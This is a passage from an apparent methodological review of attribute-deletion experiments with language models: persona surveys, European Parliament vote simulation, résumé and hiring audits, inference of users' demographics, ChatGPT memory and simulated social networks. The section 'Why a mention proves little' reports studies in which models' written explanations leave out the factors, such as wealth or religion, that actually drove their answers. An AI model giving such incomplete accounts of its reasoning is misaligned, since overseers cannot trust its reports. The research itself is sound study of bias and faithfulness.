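Beck and colleagues also found that results varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of presenting the same persona to five open models. They combined three formats (direct address, third person and interview) with three ways of indicating race and gender: a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", category labels, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". The interview format and the use of names made self-descriptions less stereotyped and brought survey answers closer to those of real people.

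Names complicate an ablation. "Ms. Garcia" indicates gender and ethnicity without stating either, so deleting the word "Hispanic" but keeping the name does not remove ethnicity from the prompt. Gender is also hard to remove when a title conveys it.

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on American policy opinions and found that reordering the facts in a prompt, without changing their wording, could shift estimates of public opinion by double digits. Deleting an attribute moves the ones after it, so the apparent effect of the deletion may come partly from the change in position.

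Some of this variation cancels out if the researcher uses the same wording with and without the attribute. For example, wording that makes all ratings harsher does so in both conditions. Variation remains if the wording changes the effect of the attribute itself.

For party, Crainic, Yee and Koh's *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* used a specification curve, which runs an analysis under many defensible choices and compares all the results. There were 2,592 combinations of model, persona, question framing, system instructions, temperature (the amount of randomness in the output) and number of worked examples. The paper used six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES) survey, and reported 600 specifications. The difference between the parties was in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third.

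The size of the models' party gap was less reliable than its direction. On the better-posed questions, the models' gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the human gap, within the range that Bang and colleagues found. On gun control, question framing explained 16% of the variance in answers and the choice of model explained 6.5%, but on the other two questions the choice of model explained the most.

Party has an unusually strong effect, and the effects of other factors can be less stable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 configurations of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates toward it. Across them, the anchoring effect ranged from negative to stronger than is typical in people.

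### How many wordings to average over

The specification curve allows a rough calculation. Suppose each wording independently shows the correct direction of an effect with probability p, and a researcher goes by the majority of m wordings, where m is odd. Then

probability of error = the sum, over all k > m/2, of C(m, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(m − k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k wordings out of m. With the two levels of consistency that Crainic and colleagues found, the chance of getting the direction wrong is:

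| Wordings | p = 0.95 | p = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |

Three wordings are therefore enough to find the direction of a strong and consistent effect, while a less consistent one takes five to nine. These numbers are too low if wordings tend to give the wrong direction together. The percentages also reflect choices other than wording, including the model. If one model shows the wrong direction under most wordings, averaging over more of them will only make the wrong direction look more certain.

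Estimating the size of an effect usually takes more wordings. If the effect has a standard deviation of s across wordings, estimating its average to within ±h takes about (2s/h)² of them. Suppose that adding age lowers kappa by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Nine wordings would give a margin of about ±0.02, and 36 would give ±0.01. With three, as Kamruzzaman and colleagues used, the margin would be at least ±0.035, which is larger than the effect. Many of the differences they found between attributes are about this small, so the ranking of attributes could change with other wordings.

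A researcher can estimate s from a pilot with about ten wordings and then decide how many to run. The wordings should differ in phrasing, format and the order of the attributes. They will still be a small and arbitrary selection from endless possibilities, a limitation that *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out for prompt comparisons in general.

The statistical test must also account for the wordings. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) shows that the standard sign test and Wilcoxon signed-rank test are invalid for simulated surveys that include equivalent wordings of the same prompt. A thousand personas under five wordings give 5,000 answers but only five observations of how wording changes the effect. A simple precaution is to calculate separately for each wording the effect of removing the attribute, and to report how much those effects vary.

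## Votes in the European Parliament, with the member's name left in the prompt

The studies described so far simulated ordinary people, whom a language model is unlikely to have read about individually. If a prompt names a politician, however, the model may have learned that person's party in training and could still use it after the party is deleted from the prompt. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) removed attributes from their prompts but kept the member's name in every one.

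The dataset contains 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. Most members belong to a national party, such as Ireland's Sinn Féin, and to one of seven European groups, which bring together parties from different countries. The full profile gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group.

To explain each proposal, the researchers included the speeches in which the groups' representatives set out their positions. They shuffled the speeches and replaced the names of politicians, parties and groups with placeholders. The model then wrote out its reasoning and voted for or against the proposal or abstained. The researchers ran each prompt three times. The study covered two Llama and two Qwen models, but the ablation used only Llama3-8B, the smaller Llama, which is far weaker than today's leading models.

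About 77% of the real votes were in favor, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. The score was weighted F1, which multiplies the F1 for each outcome by that outcome's share of the real votes and adds up the results. Suppose a model always predicts "for". It finds every vote in favor, and 77% of its predictions are right, so

F1 for "for" = 2 × 0.77 × 1 / (0.77 + 1) = 0.87

weighted F1 = 0.77 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.67

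This baseline scores 0.666 in the study. Without a persona, Llama3-8B voted for 46 of the 47 proposals, so its default votes nearly matched the baseline.

### Adding one attribute to the name

The table shows weighted F1 for all members and for three of the groups: the center-left S&D, the right-wing ECR and the far-right ID.

| Added to the name | All members | S&D | ECR | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
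| Nothing | 0.681 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.222 |
| Age | 0.674 | 0.882 | 0.371 | 0.210 |
| Gender | 0.682 | 0.885 | 0.378 | 0.224 |
| Birthplace | 0.683 | 0.874 | 0.404 | 0.241 |
| Country | 0.684 | 0.890 | 0.380 | 0.208 |
| European group | 0.718 | 0.900 | 0.417 | 0.302 |
| National party | 0.722 | 0.887 | 0.483 | 0.441 |
| All six | 0.728 | 0.901 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

Adding the full profile to the name raised the score by 0.047. Adding only the national party raised it by 0.041, and adding only the European group raised it by 0.037, so the two attributes overlap heavily. A model that knows European politics can infer a member's group and country from their national party, which normally sits in only one of each, but it can't infer the party from the group.

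Kreutner and colleagues call national party the strongest predictor and say this fits research on whom members answer to. Overall, party scored only 0.004 higher than group, which is too small a difference to support that conclusion. Scores varied by less than 0.002 between runs, but repeating a prompt doesn't show how much the scores depend on which 47 proposals were used. Members of a party mostly vote together, so a different selection could easily have shifted the scores by more than 0.004. The results for the far-right group Identity and Democracy (ID) are better evidence, since party scored 0.139 higher than group there, though this may only be because Llama has more information about a party like Italy's Lega than about ID.

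For ECR and ID, party alone also gave better predictions than the full profile, so something else in the profile made the predictions worse. The study has no leave-one-out tests that could identify it.

Age, birthplace, gender and country changed the overall score by between −0.007 and 0.003. They may have changed many individual predictions, but the study reports no flip rates for them. For S&D, any attribute had little chance to improve the score, because always predicting "for" scores 0.909, higher than every prompt in the table.

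The gain from adding the group also understates how much groups determine votes. The researchers trained a conventional text classifier to label each group's speech as for or against the proposal, then assigned that position to all the group's members. This method scored 0.762, well above Llama3-8B with the full profile, but it had an advantage because it used information about which group gave each speech.

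### What the name gives away

The "name only" prompt can still reveal a member's party. In *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of US congressional hearings, the wording of a question predicted the questioner's party with 59% accuracy, and leaving speakers' names in the text raised this to 92%.

Kreutner and colleagues looked for signs of recall in the reasoning that Llama3-8B wrote when it was given only a member's name. For 150 of the 653 members who belonged to a group, the reasoning mentioned the correct group at least once. The share ranged from about 9% in ECR and ID to 55% among the Greens. These figures could be too low, because a model can use information about a member without writing it down. They could also be too high, because a member who voted on all 47 proposals had 141 reasoning texts, any of which could name the correct group by chance. "Greens" is a likely guess because so many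 of the proposals concern the environment. Counting how often the model mentioned a wrong group would help show how many of the correct mentions were guesses.

When a model can recall an attribute from the member's name, removing that attribute from the prompt understates how much the predictions rely on it. Suppose that stating the party raises accuracy by 8 points for members whose party a model cannot recall and by nothing for the rest. A model that recalls the party of a quarter of the members would gain 6 points overall, and one that recalls it for three quarters would gain 2. The second model appears to rely less on party, although both use it in the same way.

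For Llama3-8B, the distortion was probably small. The name alone raised the score only from about 0.666 to 0.681, and the full profile still improved predictions for the 150 members whose political group had been mentioned. Newer models recognize more people. Wang and Song (2026) found in *When the Text Is Silent* that three commercial models recognized 93–99% of 995 public figures. Those people were among the most viewed on Wikipedia, whereas most members of the European Parliament are far more obscure.

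Wang and Song also tested when models use memorized facts. They wrote short texts about a person with either a famous or an invented name, and asked models for the person's occupation, age and country according to the text alone. When the text contradicted the facts about the famous person, no model gave the memorized answer. When the text left out the answer, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the memorized occupation for 17.0% of the famous names and none of the invented ones. The other two models correctly answered that the text didn't include the information.

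When an attribute such as party is deleted from the prompt, the model may fill it in from what it remembers about the named member. A party stated in the prompt probably overrides that memory, so memory matters most when the party is deleted and the model is supposed to lack the information. The effect may be stronger in vote prediction, where the prompt asks the model to be the politician and doesn't forbid outside knowledge.

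To guard against recall of the vote results, Kreutner and colleagues chose a Llama model whose stated training cutoff came before the first of the 47 votes. The model's training data could still have included information about the members' parties and their positions on similar proposals.

### How to check for recall

The easiest way to check whether the model can identify a member's party from the name is to ask it in a separate call. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, did this before an experiment on the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They asked about each leader 20 times, and also about two invented Spanish names and a meaningless code. The model named the correct party every time and never claimed to recognize the invented names or the code. With 710 members, researchers could report the effect of adding party to the prompt separately for members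 whose party the model names correctly and for the rest. Some correct answers will be guesses based on the nationality of the name, so the invented names should come from the same countries as the members.

Comparing well-known members with obscure ones requires no extra questions, but fame is only a rough guide to whether a model recognizes a name. Even among the least viewed third of the people in Wang and Song's study, the models recognized at least 89%. Obscure names can also affect a model's outputs. For politicians, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a shared first name often made outputs more alike than a shared party did. Prominent members may also be more or less predictable for reasons unrelated to the model, so it is more useful to compare how much adding the party improves predictions of each member's votes.

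The most direct test is to replace the real name with an invented one of the same gender and origin, leave everything else unchanged, and score the predictions against the real member's votes. Any accuracy lost in the "name only" condition then came from knowledge of the person. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used invented names for a similar reason, because models that inferred the race of US officials from their names might have been recalling the officials themselves. A small misspelling is not enough, since Wang and Song's models linked names one edit away from a famous name to the real person in 66–95% of cases. Two of the models also reported recognizing 15–20% of the fully invented names, so these need checking too.

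Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) left out the name in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*. Their prompts gave the topic of a European Parliament debate and the member's own speech. Adding the member's European political group usually improved accuracy, and for ECR members it raised Gemini 2.5's from 76% to 87%. But the speech is a strong proxy for the vote. Without it, two models given the topic and the member's gender were right about half the time, no better than chance on this balanced dataset.

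Yang and colleagues also varied the gender stated in the prompt, using each member's true gender, the opposite gender, male for everyone, and female for everyone. Accuracy was usually lowest when everyone was female, which they interpret as bias, but their own figures are a reason for caution. The true and opposite conditions together describe every member once as male and once as female, as do the all-male and all-female conditions, so the two pairs should have the same average accuracy. For Claude 3.5 the averages were 82.1% and 79.9%. This 2.2-point gap, due to random variation or some unreported difference between the runs, is about as large as most of the gender effects.

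### Which attributes the model mentions

As a second measure, Kreutner and colleagues searched Llama3-8B's reasoning for each member's actual attributes and counted how often they appeared.

| Attribute | Change in F1 when added to the name | Mentioned when it is the only one added | Mentioned in the full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| National party | +0.041 | 55.4% | 51.4% |
| European group | +0.037 | 49.4% | 31.1% |
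| Country | +0.003 | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Birthplace | +0.002 | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| Gender | +0.001 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Age | −0.007 | 2.9% | 0.02% |

With the full profile in the prompt, the frequency of each attribute's mentions in Llama's texts correlates at 0.93, across the six attributes, with the change in F1 when that attribute is removed. National party ranks first on both measures, followed by political group. The researchers treat this as further support for the importance of national parties. The correlation drops to 0.67 when the mentions come from prompts that added only one attribute, mainly because of country. The member's country appeared in 61% of those texts, more often than party, but adding it hardly improved Llama's vote predictions.

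Simple word searches also miscount. The search for national parties required the official name, so it would have missed "CDU" as a mention of "Christlich Demokratische Union Deutschlands". The gender search overcounts, because the words for women it found seem to refer to proposals, such as the one on violence against women, rather than to the member. These words appeared in about 6% of the texts whether the member was a man or a woman.

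Many mentions of party are part of the role-play. The published examples, from the larger Llama, tend to open with a phrase such as "As a representative of Sinn Féin". In that example, the model argues passionately for the nature restoration law and votes for it, but the real member voted against it.

### Why a mention proves little

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured how far the information models cite in their explanations differs from the information that affects their answers. They removed or swapped one piece of information in a question, measured how much the distribution of answers changed, and compared this with how often the model's explanations cited that information. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, and the model had to say who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks,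 which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

A model's explanation can therefore cite a fact that barely affected its answer and omit one that affected it a great deal. Such omissions are common with sensitive characteristics. On a set of questions involving these characteristics, explanations from the two GPT models consistently left out people's social identity, however much it affected the answers. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. When religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited it. Reasoning models also acknowledge relying on hints planted in a question less than 20% of the time, according to research summarized in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

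Arcuschin and colleagues also distinguish repeating a fact from citing it as a reason. Grok 4.1 Fast's output often included applicants' demographics, sometimes only in a statement that they were irrelevant to the loan. A word search would count that statement the same way as one giving ethnicity as a reason for approval.

Kreutner and colleagues warn against reading the written reasoning as the model's actual decision process, but they point out that a model produces each word based on the words before it, so mentioning the party could itself influence the vote. With the full profile, writing out the reasoning raised Llama3-8B's score from 0.687 to 0.728. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed.

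To test directly whether the party named in the model's reasoning affects its vote, a researcher could stop the model just before it votes, replace that party with another, and see whether the vote changes. If it doesn't, the model may still be using the party stated in the prompt, so the researcher would have to change it there as well or look for it in the model's internal activity.

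## Choosing between candidates and answering users when the attribute is not stated

An organization that wants a model to ignore a sensitive characteristic can delete it from the prompt, but other details may still reveal it. In the European Parliament experiments, a member's name was sometimes enough to reveal the party. Most job applicants and chatbot users aren't famous, so a model has to infer the characteristic from weaker clues, such as first names, languages, hobbies and earlier conversations.

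### Choosing one of two people

Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes experiments in which 20 models each chose between two people. In 12 scenarios, the person chosen would get a favorable outcome, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university, and in 12 others an unfavorable one, such as a layoff, an eviction or a deportation.

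The models compared pairs of documents written by language models, such as application letters and managers' reports. Each document had a name and a gender or ethnicity at the top. Every pair appeared twice, with the labels exchanged the second time, so a stronger document helped both groups equally. Rozado then repeated the test with the gender or ethnicity removed but the names kept.

| Comparison in favorable scenarios | Share of choices | Cohen's h |
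|---|---|---|
| Woman over man, gender stated | 56.4% | 0.26 |
| Woman over man, gender line deleted | 54.1% | 0.16 |
| First-listed candidate over second-listed | 57.2% | 0.29 |

Cohen's h measures the difference between two shares p and q:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√q)

Near 50%, h is about twice the difference between the shares. By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The first row comes from 23,983 decisions. In unfavorable scenarios, the models showed almost no preference, choosing men 51.3% of the time.

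For ethnicity, the candidates were Black, white, Asian or Hispanic, and most individual models showed no significant difference between the groups. In the pooled results for all 20 models, white candidates did slightly worse in favorable scenarios, with a Cramer's V of 0.035. Rozado gives no sample size for this run, but the test statistic implies about 35,000 decisions if the analysis counted both candidates in each. If the four groups appeared equally often and only white candidates differed from the rest, the models chose white candidates about 47% of the time and the others about 51%. V was 0.13 for gender and 0.14 for the order of the candidates, both roughly four times the value for ethnicity.

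When Rozado deleted the ethnicity line, the groups' selection rates became roughly equal. Deleting the line may work less well in practice. Every group had the same documents, so only the line and the name could indicate ethnicity, whereas a real application might mention a historically Black college or volunteer work at a mosque. The names were also weak clues, because they came from the 200 most common names in each group, and many common American names occur in several groups. First names indicate gender much more reliably, which probably explains why deleting the gender line removed only about a third of women's advantage.

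### Audits that change only the name

Distinctive names make the test harder. In a well-known field experiment, economists send employers fictitious résumés that differ only in whether the applicant's name is typical of Black or white Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applicants for each. The models saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to whether they would offer a phone interview, so the order of candidates could not affect the result.

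GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black names. The gap was 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human recruiters. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the comparison includes only one model from the older generation.

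Some peer-reviewed audits found the opposite preference. The literature review in *Small Changes, Big Impact* by Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) reports that two 2024 studies, by Nghiem and colleagues and by Wilson and Caliskan, found significant preferences for white-associated profiles. Iso and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models had less racial and gender bias but were still biased by educational background. An audit of one model therefore does not reliably predict how the next one will behave.

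The gap also hides changes that cancel each other out. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It favored the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points in favor of Black names but treated the applicants differently in 15.2% of pairs, so about four-fifths of its changes canceled out. Comparing white names with other white names would show how many of these changes have nothing to do with race.

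### What a résumé reveals without a name

Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, left out names, and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models tested identified ethnicity from these details with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980.

To see which details mattered, they removed the details cumulatively in a fixed order (a cumulative ablation) and asked Gemini 3 Flash to identify the applicant's group after each removal.

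| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity. But because Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, the table can't show whether the other details would also have been enough. Chen and Xiao (2026) make this criticism in *Beyond the Name* and test the other details on their own. Their 620 Australian résumés all listed English as the only language and differed only in community work, activities and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues the rate ranged from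 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

An employer can use a simple rule to delete the languages line from a résumé, but clues spread through ordinary sentences are much harder to remove. But a model that can identify someone's background does not necessarily use it. When the models in Chen and Xiao's study scored each résumé separately from 0 to 100, the scores for minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points on average.

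Tan and colleagues found larger differences. In direct comparisons with a résumé that had none of the added details, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 models. Résumés with details suggesting a Chinese man usually did best, and those suggesting an Indian or Malay candidate usually ranked lowest. The two studies differed in their countries, models and clues, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, and they interpret the results as a measure of the models' vulnerability to such clues rather than of real-world discrimination.

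The form of the question can also create a difference between groups. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties between two résumés, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time. When they forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and the ratio of minority to Anglo selection rates was 0.39. That apparent disadvantage disappeared when ties were allowed.

This may also explain part of Rozado's results, since those prompts asked for one name and did not offer a tie as an option. The preferences for women and for the first candidate may largely show how models choose between candidates they would rate about equally. These preferences would still matter to an applicant, because an employer with one vacancy has to choose someone. Rozado recommends running each comparison several times with the candidates in random order and averaging the results.

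### Guessing who is asking

People who ask a chatbot for help rarely state their race or education, but the model may guess them. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked the models to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. The questions contained no demographic information, so the correct response was always that the model could not tell.

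GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most guesses described the writer as male, white, urban, well-off and highly educated. Instructing models to abstain almost eliminated guesses about gender and race. Because the original prompt asked for a guess, these figures measure only how willing models are to guess when asked.

In a second experiment, Panda and colleagues tested whether models guess a writer's gender without being asked. Three models answered each question once with no information about the writer, once for a man and once for a woman. The neutral answer was slightly closer in meaning to the answer for the gender that the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 mini attributed to men, the neutral answer's average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female one. The researchers conclude that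 a hidden guess shaped the neutral answer. But a model may also remark on a stated gender that clashes with the stereotype for a topic. Such remarks would make that answer differ more from the neutral one even if the model had made no guess in the neutral case.

With enough text, guesses about politics can be fairly accurate. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users. They labeled the Reddit users by their popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum and excluded comments from those two forums. Random guessing would give an F1 of 0.5.

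| GPT-4o's predictions | F1 on Debate.org | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| From one text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| From a person's texts on nonpolitical topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| From a person's texts on politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The second and third rows combine the model's most confident predictions. On Reddit, the model predicted a person's party almost as well from their nonpolitical comments as from their political ones. Some of the useful words were plainly political, such as "abortion" in discussions of health, but "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" also helped. Accuracy remained strong after the researchers used a stricter filter to remove political content from the nonpolitical texts.

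Weak clues to a person's party are more accurate in combination. If each text indicates the right party 60% of the time, independently of the others, the party indicated by the majority of 21 texts will be right about 83% of the time. Texts by one person are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller. The people in this study were also unusually open about their politics, and the typical user would be harder to classify. Still, deleting party from a long record of someone's writing removes much less information than deleting it from a persona of five facts.

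### ChatGPT with memory on and off

ChatGPT infers demographic information about its users and retains their opinions through its memory and custom instructions, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025). In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton tested whether this affects what people read about elections.

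The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not share it with ChatGPT.

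Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3, favoring the Democratic side, to +3, favoring the Republican side, without knowing which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers subtracted the ordinary variation between answers:

memory effect = average difference between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − average difference between two memory-off answers

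The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This measure would also rise if memory made answers more variable without favoring either side. But with memory on, answers also moved consistently toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. That is about 0.08 points, equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a whole point.

Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made such a recommendation, both with memory on. Most of the shift seems to come from what the answers emphasized.

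Turning memory off is a block ablation of everything ChatGPT has stored from earlier conversations, including any party the user has stated and the user's job, religion, family and hobbies. The result therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT inferred anyone's politics. For example, a farmer who asks about tariffs may get an answer about crop exports because the farm is in ChatGPT's memory, and that emphasis may happen to favor one party.

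The ablation is also incomplete, because ChatGPT can often still access a user's full name, approximate location and usage data with memory off. If these tilt answers toward the user's party, they do so with memory on or off, so the comparison understates the total effect of personalization.

As with the members of the European Parliament, the researchers could separately ask the model to name each user's party, this time with memory on, and check whether the shift occurs only among users whose party it names correctly. A stronger test would delete only the memories that reveal a user's politics.

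The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. The direction of the shift is significant only at the 5% level, so the estimate of 0.10 could easily change as they refine their methods and data.

### Checking what the remaining text reveals

An ablation is easier to interpret if researchers check whether someone could still infer the attribute from the rest of the prompt. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The paper tested whether training models on the opinions of particular demographic groups changed how readily the models agreed with users, so the posts had to reveal as little as possible about their writers.

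A language model first rated how easily a reader could infer each attribute and discarded posts with more than faint clues. Three annotators then judged 160 posts, including 120 that the model had kept. The table shows how many of those 120 still revealed each attribute, according to a majority of the annotators.

| Attribute | Posts that revealed it | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
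| Political orientation | 1 | 0.8% | 0.1–4.6% |
| Income | 1 | 0.8% | 0.1–4.6% |
| Education | 7 | 5.8% | 2.9–11.6% |
| Gender | 22 | 18.3% | 12.4–26.2% |
| Marital status | 22 | 18.3% | 12.4–26.2% |

Experiments with these posts can therefore support stronger conclusions about politics than about gender. If a model responds differently to two posts, an unstated gender is more likely to be part of the reason than an unstated party. The check also shows that an automatic filter isn't enough. Across all 160 posts, the filter missed 75 cases in which the annotators could infer an attribute and raised only eight false alarms.

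But the annotators may have missed clues too. Nobody knew the writers' real politics, so the check measured whether annotators thought they could infer them. A model may also detect patterns that people overlook. GPT-4o's F1 for party was 0.606 on single nonpolitical Reddit texts, clearly better than chance, although many of those texts might look neutral to a reader.

Asking the model to name the deleted attribute is a better check when researchers know the right answers. If its accuracy is at chance, the deletion has probably worked, though a model may also refuse to guess or fail to name an attribute that still affects its answers. Finding every clue in the text may be impossible, which is one reason to try removing race or gender from the model's internal activity instead.

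### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

Swap tests and ablations mainly provide evidence about treatment. If changing only an applicant's stated sex loses them the job more often than random variation would explain, the model is treating people differently because of sex. Even if deleting sex changes nothing, the model may still be using a proxy for it. An employer who deliberately uses a proxy to exclude a group can also be liable for disparate treatment.

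A model can treat people differently and still produce equal totals. For example, a model might favor men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, and hire equal numbers of men and women. Its overall selection rates would look fair, even though some applicants of each sex lost a job because of their sex.

A model can also select one group less often without being told who belongs to it. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has taken more than a year off work, and accepts 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. If the prompts never stated applicants' sex, deleting it would change no decisions, yet women's selection rate is only 42 / 60 = 0.70 of men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a traditional rule of thumb in US employment cases, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The employer would then have to show that the rule about career breaks is necessary for the job, and could still lose if a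 less harmful rule would work as well.

Measuring impact therefore requires data on real applicants' outcomes. Rozado's experiments and the résumé studies gave every group equally good qualifications. That is right for testing whether a model treats groups differently, but it leaves out the differences in experience, education and career breaks that can make a neutral rule affect groups unequally. An artificial test can also suggest an impact that isn't there. For example, the ratio of 0.39 in Chen and Xiao's study is far below the four-fifths threshold, but it came from forbidding ties.

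Equal selection rates can conflict with equal treatment. An employer could equalize selection rates by adding points to women's scores, but that would treat applicants differently because of sex. Rozado also points out that if the groups differ in how many applicants are qualified, an imperfect model mathematically cannot accept unqualified applicants from both groups at the same rate and also have the same share of qualified people among those it accepts from each group. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because an ablation can't determine that.

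Rozado recommends hiding demographic information from the model while monitoring the outcomes for each group. The employer then needs to record applicants' characteristics where the model can't see them. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) similarly masks personal information in real résumés and then calculates measures modeled on adverse-impact analysis, the employment industry's usual test for unequal outcomes.

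Some regulators already require such checks. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, as Gao and colleagues note. They also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

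Some of these laws give political opinion less protection. The main US federal law against employment discrimination covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin but not political affiliation, although some states protect employees' political activity. An American employer whose model infers applicants' politics from their hobbies may therefore not break federal employment law, unless those hobbies are also a proxy for religion or race. EU data protection law, by contrast, gives special protection to political opinions, religion and ethnic origin.

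## Removing party loyalty step by step from simulated social media users

The earlier experiments scored one answer or decision at a time. In a simulated social network, a language model plays hundreds of users (called agents) who react to each other's posts, so slightly too much partisanship in each agent could produce a deeply divided network. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this by removing partisan statements from the agents' persona prompts while leaving the platform unchanged.

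The platform came from Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, who had 500 agents post, repost and follow one another on a simple imitation of Twitter. They built the agents from ANES respondents and measured political division with the E-I index:

E-I = (links between parties − links within parties) / (links between parties + links within parties)

The index is −1 when nobody follows a member of the other party, and about 0 when two equally large parties follow each other at random. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of links crossed party lines. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, including a chronological feed and hidden biographies. The most successful change raised the index to −0.74, which one of the five unmodified runs had also reached. They suggested that the division may stem from the architecture of social media, where emotional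 reposting determines whom people discover and follow.

But the personas could also explain it. If an agent's prompt says that it hates the other party, changing the feed may not lead it to follow that party's supporters.

### Three layers of partisanship

Michailidis and colleagues turned the answers of 2020 ANES respondents into personas and removed three kinds of statement, in this order:

| Layer | Example |
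|---|---|
| Love and hate statements | "You love Democrats, Joe Biden, scientists, and journalists." |
| Party identification | "You are a strong Democrat." |
| Past vote | "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020." |

The first layer came from "feeling thermometers", on which respondents rate parties, organizations and movements from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more became "love", and one of 10 or less became "hate". The removals were cumulative, so the last version lacked all three layers. Every version kept the person's ideology (such as "slightly liberal"), the problems they considered most important, their demographics and their interests. Removing everything political would obviously have reduced polarization.

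Each agent also had a public biography of up to 140 characters, which the model wrote from the persona. Other agents could read the biography but not the full persona, which was included in every prompt the agent received. The researchers first removed the partisan statements from the biographies alone, and then from both the biographies and the personas.

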